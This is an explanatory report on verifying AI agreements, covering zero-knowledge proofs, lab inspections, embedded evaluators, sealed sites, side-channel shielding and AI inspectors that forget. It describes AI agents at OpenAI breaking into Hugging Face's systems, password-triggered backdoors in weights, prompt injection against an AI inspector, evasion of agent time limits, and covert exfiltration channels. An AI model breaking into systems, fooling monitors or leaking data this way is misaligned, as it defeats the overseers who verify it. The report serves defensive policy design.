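A zero-knowledge proof takes little computation to check but a great deal to produce. In a 2026 experiment with tiny models, proving one token of output took more than a million times as long as generating it. The verifier can ask for proofs of only a sample of tokens, chosen after the model has generated them, as it does with replay. If the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. Most people who write about verification have still dismissed zero-knowledge proofs because they take so much computation to produce.

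The data centre with 200,000 GPUs in the earlier example generates about 10 trillion tokens of answers a day, so even at a rate of one in a billion, the operator would have to produce about 10,000 proofs daily. If they all succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's output was false. An operator could expect to get about a billion false tokens out before the verifier caught one. At a few bytes per token, that is only a few gigabytes.

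That estimate was too optimistic. A model uses every earlier token in the conversation to generate each new one. Specialists have reportedly objected that a proof would have to cover all of those tokens, so the computation it requires would grow with the length of the conversation. If conversations averaged 10,000 tokens, each proof would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The operator could then produce only about one proof a day, and the verifier would need about 300 days of successful checks to rule out a false share of 1%.

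The operator can avoid this because a model normally stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recalculating them. If the operator commits to these results as the model produces them, each proof only has to cover a single step, from the stored results to the next token and its intermediate results. But a false step can then contain false intermediate results as well as a false token. For Kimi K3, these may come to about 30 kilobytes per token, according to an estimate by ChatGPT. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes rather than a few gigabytes.

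Proving whole conversations would not reduce this total. The operator could expect to get out 10 trillion false tokens, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each, before being caught. The single-step method is still much better because it gives the verifier thousands of chances a day to catch a false token.

Thirty terabytes is enough data to steal a model but may not be enough to train one. In a large secret run across 1,000 racks, each rack could send out only about 30 gigabytes before the operator should expect to be caught. That is roughly one compressed update of the kind used for Covenant-72B. Reinforcement learning needs to send out much less, so the proofs would protect less well against it.

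The proofs have other problems. They are easier to produce for whole numbers than for the rounded decimals that GPUs use, and in the same experiments, switching to whole numbers made proving about ten times faster. But the whole-number version sometimes gives a different next token from the real model, and if the verifier accepts either token, an operator can hide about 0.3 bits of information in each token. Bugs in earlier proof systems have also allowed people to prove false statements without anyone noticing. And most proof systems for AI models hide the weights but reveal the architecture, which may also be a trade secret.

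With zero-knowledge proofs of training, a developer could show that a declared training run followed the rules without revealing its methods, which are the secrets most easily lost to an inspector. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as substantially harder than proving inference, because training runs are long and each step depends on the one before. Even proving only a sample of the steps would not help much at the present computing overhead. According to an estimate in Clymer's appendix, a frontier training run might take a few hundred thousand steps, so with a million-fold overhead, proving one complete step would take more computing than the entire run.

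In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) nevertheless argue that there is no fundamental obstacle to verifying frontier training this way. They want an overhead below 10%, which they consider the most that frontier developers could tolerate. A developer could then prove how much computing a run used and that it had filtered out certain kinds of data, without revealing its training method. Existing systems handle only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

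## How much of an AI company's data would inspectors need to see?

Until zero-knowledge proofs can cover the training of large models, inspectors will have to read a company's files to enforce some rules. How much they must read depends on what the agreement forbids. They can count chips without reading any files, and they can use hashes and a small sample of a data centre's records to check that it runs only approved models. But to enforce limits on how a company does research, they would have to read code, training data and work logs and question the staff, and would learn most of the company's algorithmic secrets in the process.

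### What each rule requires

| Rule | What inspectors need | What they learn about the company |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of AI chips | Chip makers' records and visits to data centres | How many chips it has, and where |
| No large-scale AI research at all | The same, plus declarations of how it uses the chips | Little more |
| Only approved models may run | Hashes, random samples of records and a review of the inference code | The models' architecture and some ways of running them efficiently |
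| Only certain kinds of training | Training code and data, and test results from before and after | Most of its training methods |
| Limits on AI systems that do AI research | Code, job logs, messages and interviews | Nearly everything |

A total ban on large-scale research is the strictest of these rules and one of the least intrusive to verify. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could enforce it through declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to the computers. But if an agreement allows some research and forbids the rest, inspectors have to tell the two apart. Suppose two training runs use the same number of chips for the same number of days. One teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the other makes it a better programmer. Inspectors couldn't tell these runs apart with a power meter, because the difference is in the training data.

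AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) lists ways to limit AI systems that develop better AI systems. Inspectors could cap how long AI agents work on their own, track how much computing power a company spends on its own use of AI, and forbid agents from starting training runs. They would also examine the jobs that use the most computing power to decide whether each was research into more capable models.

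A company could report how long its agents worked without revealing what they did. But it could get around a time limit by stopping its agents every hour and restarting them with the notes they had left. Inspectors would have to read the notes to detect this.

A 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of how much data it takes to judge automated research. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its list of what it received, reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different kinds of training, records of efficiency gains, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of lines of code, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.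 Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. If a treaty had capped the rate of improvement at 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have been sure that Anthropic had exceeded the cap, even though the company cooperated and supplied most of the data METR asked for.

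Such access can still expose problems. METR used a private version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Inspectors inside the company

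AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would give inspectors access to nearly everything. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, alongside the researchers and data-centre staff. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read the company's messages, work logs, code repositories and records of how it uses its chips, but they couldn't change anything. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security does.

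AI companies already do much of the necessary monitoring, according to AI Frontiers. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. A company would only have to combine these records and let the inspectors read them. AI systems, the company's own or ones the inspectors trust, could search the records and pass suspicious items to a person.

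With this access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules about post-training, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. An agreement might permit training in medicine or training that makes a model harder to misuse, but forbid training that makes it much more capable in general. Inspectors would examine what the data was meant to teach, and would test the model before and after post-training.

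People who doubt that a slowdown is possible usually say that governments will reject any monitoring that exposes trade secrets, and that monitoring that protects them is not ready. AI Frontiers agrees that it is not ready, but argues for letting inspectors see the secrets because rivals can steal them anyway. It says this could work for years while engineers develop better devices. Like Shavit, it cites nuclear inspections between Russia and the United States as a precedent.

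Inspectors who read an AI company's code to check whether a training run is legal may also learn how to repeat the run, whereas arms inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work.

### What would they miss?

AI Frontiers is right that whole-lab inspection needs no new kind of device, but logs can be falsified too. It distrusts current monitoring technology because a government could extract secret keys from chips or flip bits in the chips with lasers. A government that can do this can also edit a log. An operator could record a secret training run as a routine test of an approved model, or leave it out. Hash commitments would not expose either deception, because the log would be false from the start.

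A false entry in the company's records would have to agree with the messages, code changes and electricity bills around it, and any employee who noticed a mismatch might report it. Whole-lab inspection would therefore probably work well against a company acting alone. If the government were helping the company cheat, a few dozen people could use separate tools, talk in person and keep everything off the company's systems, but they would still need chips. To catch them, inspectors would have to compare the logs with evidence the company does not control, such as the traffic through a network tap. Inspectors could also pick a logged job at random and have it rerun.

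Reviewers of AI companies have so far mostly relied on the companies' honesty. For METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic provided all the internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees that METR used. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

The volume of records is another problem. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each send 50 messages a day. An inspector who spends ten seconds on each message can read about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 250,000 would take 87 inspectors. They would have no time left for code, experiment logs or the output of the company's AI agents, which may be much longer than what its employees write.

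If an AI system read the messages first and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to check about 250 a day. At five minutes each, three inspectors could handle them. Inspecting a whole lab therefore looks practical, provided the AI system flags the messages that matter.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 suggests that access to a lot of data might not be enough. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the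 agents' results often lacked key details, or were wrong or overconfident. OpenAI already knew about the break-in and had invited the researchers to study it, whereas inspectors looking for a hidden violation would have to find it in records that the cheater had prepared for them.

It also matters who supplies the AI system that searches. A company could train its own system to overlook certain projects. If the inspectors supply the system, it will read the company's code and messages, so the company will want to know what it retains and where it sends its results. Running it in an isolated room like the one Cankaya proposes for replay would be one solution, but whole-lab inspection would then depend on some of the technology it was meant to avoid.

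Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but only if employees dare to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk. An engineer who confided in an inspector from a rival country could be charged with espionage.

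### Publishing nearly all research

The AI Futures Project goes further and recommends making almost all frontier AI research public. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls this Total Research Transparency and recommends it over several alternatives, including a sealed site that lets almost no information out. Checking an agreement would require much less disclosure. At minimum, the plan calls for the American and Chinese governments to each see how the other side uses its computing power.

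The public would see research data centres, but not the contents of the inference data centres that serve customers. Several companies would keep their research data centres on the same campus and continue to own and run them. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, would make sure that each data centre logged its activities. The information would go into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold the model weights, the numbers a model produces while it runs, some training data and some training settings. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
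- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including all the code, the instructions people give to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. People working on the campus could read it.
- A public database would record all the information that goes in or out.

Anyone could ask for material from the transparent database, or have an AI system search it and write a report. Members of the public could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models. The material, reports and experiment results would all leave through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second. People would bid at auction to use the channel, and everyone could read a copy of what was sent through it. Finished models would travel to the inference data centres by a separate, faster route.

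At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days to send, or 17 hours if a thief could compress the weights 16-fold. The limit is therefore only a second line of defence behind the opaque database. The thief would also have to disguise the weights, because they would appear in the public record. The ten-page description of a training method from the earlier example would take a fiftieth of a second to send, but this plan is meant to disclose such information.

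The AI Futures Project wants this much openness mainly because it worries more about bad decisions by governments and companies than about secret projects. Officials who want to know whether a new model is safe currently have to ask the company that built it, because few others have seen the evidence. If the evidence were public, independent researchers and rival companies could check the company's argument that the model is safe. The public could also look for signs that a company had trained its models to be secretly loyal to the company, or that a regulator was favouring its friends.

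Companies would also have less reason to race each other. Many researchers value AI systems that reason in readable text, because people can check the reasoning. But each company has a reason to study less readable methods, in case a competitor gets ahead by using them. Under the plan, every company could see whether its competitors were working on such methods, and would have to share any advantage it gained. Cheating would be harder too, because a company would have to fool everyone who might search its logs, instead of a small team of overworked auditors.

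The plan acknowledges that secret projects would benefit from the published methods, and its main response is to limit how many new methods anyone develops. It also predicts some "safety theater", since a company might avoid studying its models' bad behaviour if it had to publish the results. It predicts opposition from leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage over competitors, and from much of the US government, which would be helping a rival.

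Readers of a public database can find only what is in it. If a company kept a training run out of the logs, millions of readers would be no better able to notice it than two auditors, unless there was an inconsistency elsewhere in the records. The plan therefore still depends on the auditors and their monitoring devices.

### An evaluator's view

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, likes the plan because she has seen how little a company has to tell an evaluator. In early 2026 she helped produce METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared the process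 to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them.

Cotra thinks total transparency would make it almost trivial to check whether a company was following an agreed rule, since outsiders could look for themselves. The rules could also be less precise, because researchers at other companies would recognise violations of a rule's spirit and point them out. This would help with limits on kinds of research, which are hard to define in advance.

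Still, she says the plan would be very hard to carry out, because the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and would itself lose much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will most likely have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. Her employer is developing this kind of auditing, and she expects it to achieve quite a lot. But she warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems.

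### The access companies allow today

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise and said evaluators would have access like an employee's. Both companies have since started letting evaluators in, on very different terms.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information from a report. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access and independence, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one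 chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The main terms are these:

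| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
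| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about unreleased models |

Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers study what happens inside their models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

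Inspecting a whole lab would take far more people than these programmes have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its records. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that a bank gets teams of examiners.

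In these programmes the company also chooses its evaluators. Anthropic will pay its first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which other evaluators object to such commercial ties.

The White House accord of September 2026 does little to settle these questions. Companies that signed the voluntary accord agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC reports that nobody has decided who will pay the auditors, what they may see or whom they will report to. OpenAI counts its new programme towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In practice, then, a company can meet its commitment with an audit whose terms it has largely set itself.

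Government testing before a model's release requires much less access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Such tests could help decide which models belong on an approved list. The testers mostly give the model tasks and study its answers, so they learn little about how the company trained it. They also can't tell whether the company later runs the same model. A verifier would have to check that with hashes and replay.

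### What companies hold back, even from evaluators they choose

METR began its assessment of research speed at Anthropic before the new programme, under terms that let the company remove any unpublished information. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. It could include its main conclusions in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

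Treaty inspectors would not have to publish what they saw, which could avoid some of these disputes. But they would report to a rival government, which could pass the details to the developers McCandlish has in mind. AI companies already worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

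Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, though it tries to share details when an assessment really needs them. So even a rule that only approved models may run could require Anthropic to reveal architecture to a rival government through the review of its inference code, when it generally withholds that information from METR, a nonprofit it invited in.

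## What would leak from inspectors who are kept isolated?

Inspectors who have read a company's code will remember some of it, but a rival gains nothing until the inspectors leave or get a message out. An agreement could therefore give them full access inside a sealed site that restricts outgoing information. This could protect model weights very well, but it would protect training methods much less well unless everyone inside stayed, possibly for years, and sent out almost nothing. Nobody has run an AI company this way with a rival's inspectors on site, so the evidence consists of rough estimates, an untested shielding design, and what security specialists know about leaks elsewhere.

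### Two kinds of sealed site

The AI Futures Project's transparency plan describes two such arrangements as alternatives to publishing nearly all research. In both, researchers work next to their computers inside a guarded perimeter that any information may enter, and American and Chinese auditors see enough to check the agreement.

Under Filtered Transparency, people can enter and leave the site. Auditors write reports on matters such as what the newest models can do, and both governments approve a redacted version of each report before it leaves. Under Algorithmic Security, researchers and auditors live on the site and may not leave or send anything out. In both cases, finished models still go to the inference data centres so that people can use them.

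| Way out | Filtered Transparency | Algorithmic Security |
|---|---|---|
| People's memories | Open whenever someone goes home | Closed while everyone stays |
| Auditors' reports | Redacted, with both governments' approval | Closed, apart from a bare verdict |
| Approved weights | Open | Open |
| Covert channels | Shielding, searches and guards | The same, but stricter |

The channel for approved weights needs high bandwidth. Inference data centres would release only a model's answers, which should keep the weights secret, but their staff could learn the model's architecture from the software that runs it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

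A dishonest researcher might also hide a message in the weights by training the model to describe a new method whenever a user types a certain password. An accomplice outside could then become a customer and type the password. The description might take up a hundred-millionth of the model's size. Auditors who tested the model would be unlikely to guess the password, so they would do better to check its training data.

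### Where do 67, 47 and 14% come from?

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published nearly all their research, 47% under Filtered Transparency, and 14% under Algorithmic Security. The forecasters call these very rough best guesses, say they are not security experts, and would like to see forecasts from people who are.

They base the figures on the kind of progress AI companies make. A new architecture fits on a few pages, whereas a huge dataset, a library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning or software tuned to one type of chip is much harder to pass on. This would explain why a third of the progress stays secret even under the plan in which companies publish nearly all their code, because they would still withhold much of the training data.

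If at most 67% could leak in practice, filtering stops only 30% of that amount, while sealing the site stops 79%. Most of the improvement comes from confining people and silencing the auditors, not from redacting reports.

The AI Futures Project expects that auditors who regularly go home will tell their governments most of the algorithms. Those governments are also best able to run a hidden data centre, so under Filtered Transparency, a method might stay hidden from the public but still reach the secret project that the other side fears most.

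The estimates don't account for how quickly anything leaks. A method that leaks after three years, when rivals may have discovered it themselves, counts as much as one that leaks within a week. There seems to be no competing estimate from security specialists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest, but their main findings describe how leaks happen and include no overall share to compare with the 14%.

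### Slow weights, fast ideas

How long a theft takes is the size of the stolen file divided by the speed of the channel. The table compares three files at four speeds:

| Speed of the channel | Method described in 10 kilobytes | 1-gigabyte dataset | 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits a second | 4.4 hours | 51 years | 51,000 years |
| 1 kilobit a second | 80 seconds | 93 days | 250 years |
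| 82 kilobits a second | 1 second | 27 hours | 3 years |
| 1 megabyte a second | A hundredth of a second | 17 minutes | 12 days |

The fastest of these speeds is the limit that the AI Futures Project would set on its public channel. The 82-kilobit figure comes from a calculation that Cankaya cites in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, about messages hidden in the exact timing of each outgoing packet. On a link that carries a gigabit a second in full-size packets, this method could leak up to 81,913 bits a second, or one per packet. Cankaya therefore wants a device at the edge of the data centre to regenerate outgoing traffic with its own timing.

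With a limit of one kilobit a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 16 years even if the thief compressed them 16-fold, which would make the theft pointless. But to keep the 10-kilobyte description from leaking for just one year, the site would have to keep the combined rate of all channels below one bit every six and a half minutes. Bandwidth limits therefore protect weights far better than ideas, and how well they protect a dataset depends on its size.

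### Shielding the building

The kilobit figure comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week study. It addresses smuggling by an operator, who might get data past the network taps with transmitters hidden inside the servers, rather than spying by inspectors. Much of the same shielding could be used at a sealed site.

Such an operator would have many options. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips transmit 300,000 bits a second by radio at close range, and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. Others sent 180,000 bits a second across six metres of air as ultrasound, and 17 million through six centimetres of steel. One team used no extra hardware and sent about 1,000 bits a second down a power line by varying how much electricity a processor used.

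All these channels obey the same law, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *C* is the most information the channel can carry in a second, *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. To hold a radio channel with a range of one gigahertz to one kilobit a second, the defender has to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

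The defender can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. Because the defender generates this noise, it can subtract it from its own sensor readings and check for hidden transmissions, which forces the smuggler to keep the signal weak. Some enclosures built to an American intelligence specification already weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. AI racks need large openings for air, power and cables, so MIRI suggests simpler sheet-metal boxes combined with jamming.

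Other parts of the design are simpler. The cooling water would fall through open air into a transparent tank, which would break the path for sound and electrical signals. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone tunnelled in from below and drilled upwards.

Power cables are harder to secure because commercial filters let low frequencies through. The 64 cables serving a group of eight racks could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second. MIRI expects added noise to cut this to tens of bits a second per cable. At 20 bits a second each, the cables could still leak about 1,300 bits a second in total.

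The parts to shield one group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, and the racks themselves cost about $32 million. The claim that shielding would cost less than 1% of the hardware it protects is based on that ratio, which is 0.1% to 0.5%. It excludes guards and inspections, and each inspection that takes apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. MIRI itself says that governments would probably want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

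The limit applies to each group of racks, and a data centre with 1,000 racks has 125 groups. If each group leaked a kilobit a second and all the signals escaped from the building, leaking a terabyte would take two years instead of 250. The outer walls would also need their own shielding. The per-group limit and the outer shielding both matter more for a sealed site than for MIRI's purpose.

MIRI also leaves some very slow channels open on purpose. In one experiment, a computer sent 40 bits a second by magnetic field through a metal cage to a receiver a metre and a half away. That is too slow to move weights or coordinate a training run, so ignoring it makes sense if the aim is to stop secret training, but a description of a new method would get through in 33 minutes.

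### Why methods are hard to contain

A spy would rarely need any of this equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its methods are spread across laptops, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. They list 44 ways methods might leak. The specialists they consulted thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting careless procedures would be highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Methods can also leak without a spy, when an employee says too much at a conference or leaves a screen where a visitor can read it.

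The RAND report sets out five levels of protection against increasingly capable adversaries. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, which many AI companies may already follow. At level three, a company classifies its information, divides its networks and runs a programme to detect disloyal staff. Levels four and five require shielded, isolated facilities, government vetting and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Companies might need government help to reach these levels and should start planning years ahead. Guarding against an inspector backed by a rival superpower presumably requires level five. The AI Futures Project thinks that even its fully sealed site would only "maybe" protect algorithms to that standard.

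At each level above the first, the main remedy is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part of the work they need. This conflicts with inspection, because someone who must judge whether a whole research programme follows the rules has to put the parts together, and then knows more than almost anyone on the staff. The inspectors could also divide the work, with one reading the training code and another the data. But a forbidden project might look innocent to both, for example if it runs ordinary training code on data meant to improve a model's ability to do AI research.

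Cankaya lists recruiting the inspectors and guards among the things a hostile verifier might do. He suggests that the operator could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. That should make it harder to plant a device or copy a file, but colleagues cannot tell what an inspector is memorising.

### What can a report give away?

Redacted reports are supposed to keep outsiders informed without revealing methods. The AI Futures Project worries that somebody could hide model weights in them, but for written reports, a short trade secret looks like the greater danger. Suppose an auditor writes 5,000 words and can choose between two equally natural wordings once in every ten words. Each choice can encode one bit, so the report can hide 500 bits. One terabyte of weights would need 16 billion reports, although long tables or images could carry far more than prose.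 A 100-character sentence naming the idea that made a new model cheaper to train would fit into two reports.

To prevent this, the operator could rewrite each report in its own words and let the auditor confirm the meaning. Tick-box forms would be safer still. Neither measure helps if the report's open content is useful to a rival.

American officials had a similar argument after the Second World War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on why General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project and cared a great deal about security, released so much information about the atomic bomb. According to Gordin, Groves guarded the most advanced technical details, while his opponents thought that even the general outline would save a rival time.

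People who redact AI reports would disagree over the same question. A competitor who read "The company halved its training costs by changing how the model handles long documents" wouldn't learn the method, but would learn where to look and that there is something to find. A government needs roughly this kind of information to know whether research is moving too fast.

### What isolation costs

Under Algorithmic Security, people outside see almost none of the evidence. The AI Futures Project describes this as "handing off trust" to the auditors. A government that sent auditors could not question them afterwards or easily tell whether somebody had bribed, threatened or fooled them. A secret distress signal would help, but a signal that the operator cannot recognise is also a covert channel.

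The staff would lose their freedom, because they would have to stay until what they knew was out of date. Fixed terms alone would not prevent leaks. If 500 people served two-year terms, about one would go home every working day knowing the latest methods. The site could move people off current research for their last year while still confining them, which would delay each leak by a year. That delay would have some value because, according to the RAND report, the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

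Few leading researchers would accept those terms, and governments would need a legal way to hold someone who changed their mind. RAND warns of a sharp conflict between security and productivity even at sites that let people go home. Lower productivity may not be much of an objection if the agreement is meant to slow AI research, but it would be a serious one if the site was also supposed to make AI safer.

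The public would no longer see the research, though customers could still use and test finished models. A small group inside would have to find every mistaken assumption in a company's argument that its model is safe. The AI Futures Project gives the example of American companies that train a shared political bias into their models. American auditors might have the same bias and see nothing wrong, and Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice or might not care.

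Secrecy would also preserve the incentive to develop AI systems whose reasoning is harder to read, and a company that built one would have a strong incentive to persuade the auditors that it was harmless. The AI Futures Project would accept more leaks to avoid these problems, but someone who feared a hidden data centre more than bad regulation would prefer secrecy.

### Inspectors that forget

Human inspectors can't be made to forget a training method, so two governments could agree to use an AI model instead. A copy of the model might read a company's records in a closed room, answer "compliant" or "not compliant", and then have its memory overwritten, with the wiping method described earlier as proof. The original model would stay outside, with no access to the records. No government has tried this, but it would avoid both confining auditors and the risk that they talk about what they saw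 after going home.

The idea has roots in older work on privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes a "recursive oversight problem", in which anyone who oversees sensitive data needs access that they could abuse. A tax auditor, for example, has to go through a firm's cash flows to look for fraud. The paper proposes a targeted test that shows the auditor only the result, together with assurance that the test ran correctly.

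Restricting inspectors to a fixed form of answer lets out so little information that it protects ideas as well as weights. One yes-or-no answer a day carries one bit, so a corrupt inspector would need 219 years to send 10 kilobytes. The rules would also have to fix the time of the answer, because an inspector who could choose which second to reply in could send about 16 more bits a day.

The number of questions needs a limit too. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, and a verifier could use them to work out a company's training settings instead of checking its compliance. Both sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

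*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar design in detail. An AI auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a computer described earlier. Before asking any questions, the verifier confirms that the auditor is the expected program. After each question, the auditor signs its verdict and a running count of the questions, and the operator's software signs to acknowledge what evidence it showed. The verifier receives a short certificate. Both sides also hold a separate report of the auditor's reasoning and detailed findings, but the verifier can read it only if the operator hands over the key.

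Because this design keeps a report that total erasure would destroy, an operator facing a false accusation could unlock it to defend itself. A guilty operator would refuse, so the agreement would need to specify how to interpret a refusal. But any stored record could also leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which once left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, accessible without a password.

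### Who would trust the machine?

If the room let out nothing except the agreed answer, the operator would not have to trust the AI inspector much, because even a model built to steal secrets could send only one bit per answer. The verifier has more at stake, because a wrong "compliant" hides a violation. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to accept that answer from the other country's model, so each would want to send its own.

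The operator would then try to fool the inspector. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* notes that researchers have used specially written emails and web pages to trick AI assistants into leaking sensitive information. A comment buried in a company's code might similarly trick an inspector into overlooking a training run. An operator with its own copy of the inspector could test records on it for months until it found a set that always passed. Cankaya points out that attackers can secretly rehearse on replicas of any verification system.

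Keeping the model secret would make rehearsal harder, but the verifier would have to bring the weights into its rival's building. The protected hardware in *Agentic Witnessing* might be good enough for a regulator checking domestic companies, but rivals would need something more like Cankaya's isolated room.

In principle, an AI system could prove its findings instead of asking anyone to trust it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers an AI system that makes a claim *x* based on confidential data *w*. The verifier should become convinced that some *w* exists for which

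*D*^*f*(*x*, *w*) = 1

and learn nothing else about *w*. Here *D* is a public test, and *f* is an outside source of answers that the test may consult. This could suit a claim such as "both governments signed an approval for this training run", which a program can check. "None of these ten million files describes forbidden research" is much harder, because nobody has written a precise test for it.

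A "not compliant" answer would be hard to act on even if the AI inspector were trustworthy. No government would admit to a violation because of one unexplained answer from its rival's machine, and the rival could hardly justify a penalty without evidence. The operator would have to open its records to human inspectors, who would then see the secrets that the closed room was protecting. False alarms would expose honest operators' secrets too. If the AI inspector raised a false alarm once in a thousand inspections, one inspection a day would force an operator to open its records about once every three years, and a hundred a day would do so every ten days.

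## How do law and earlier inspection regimes protect secrets?

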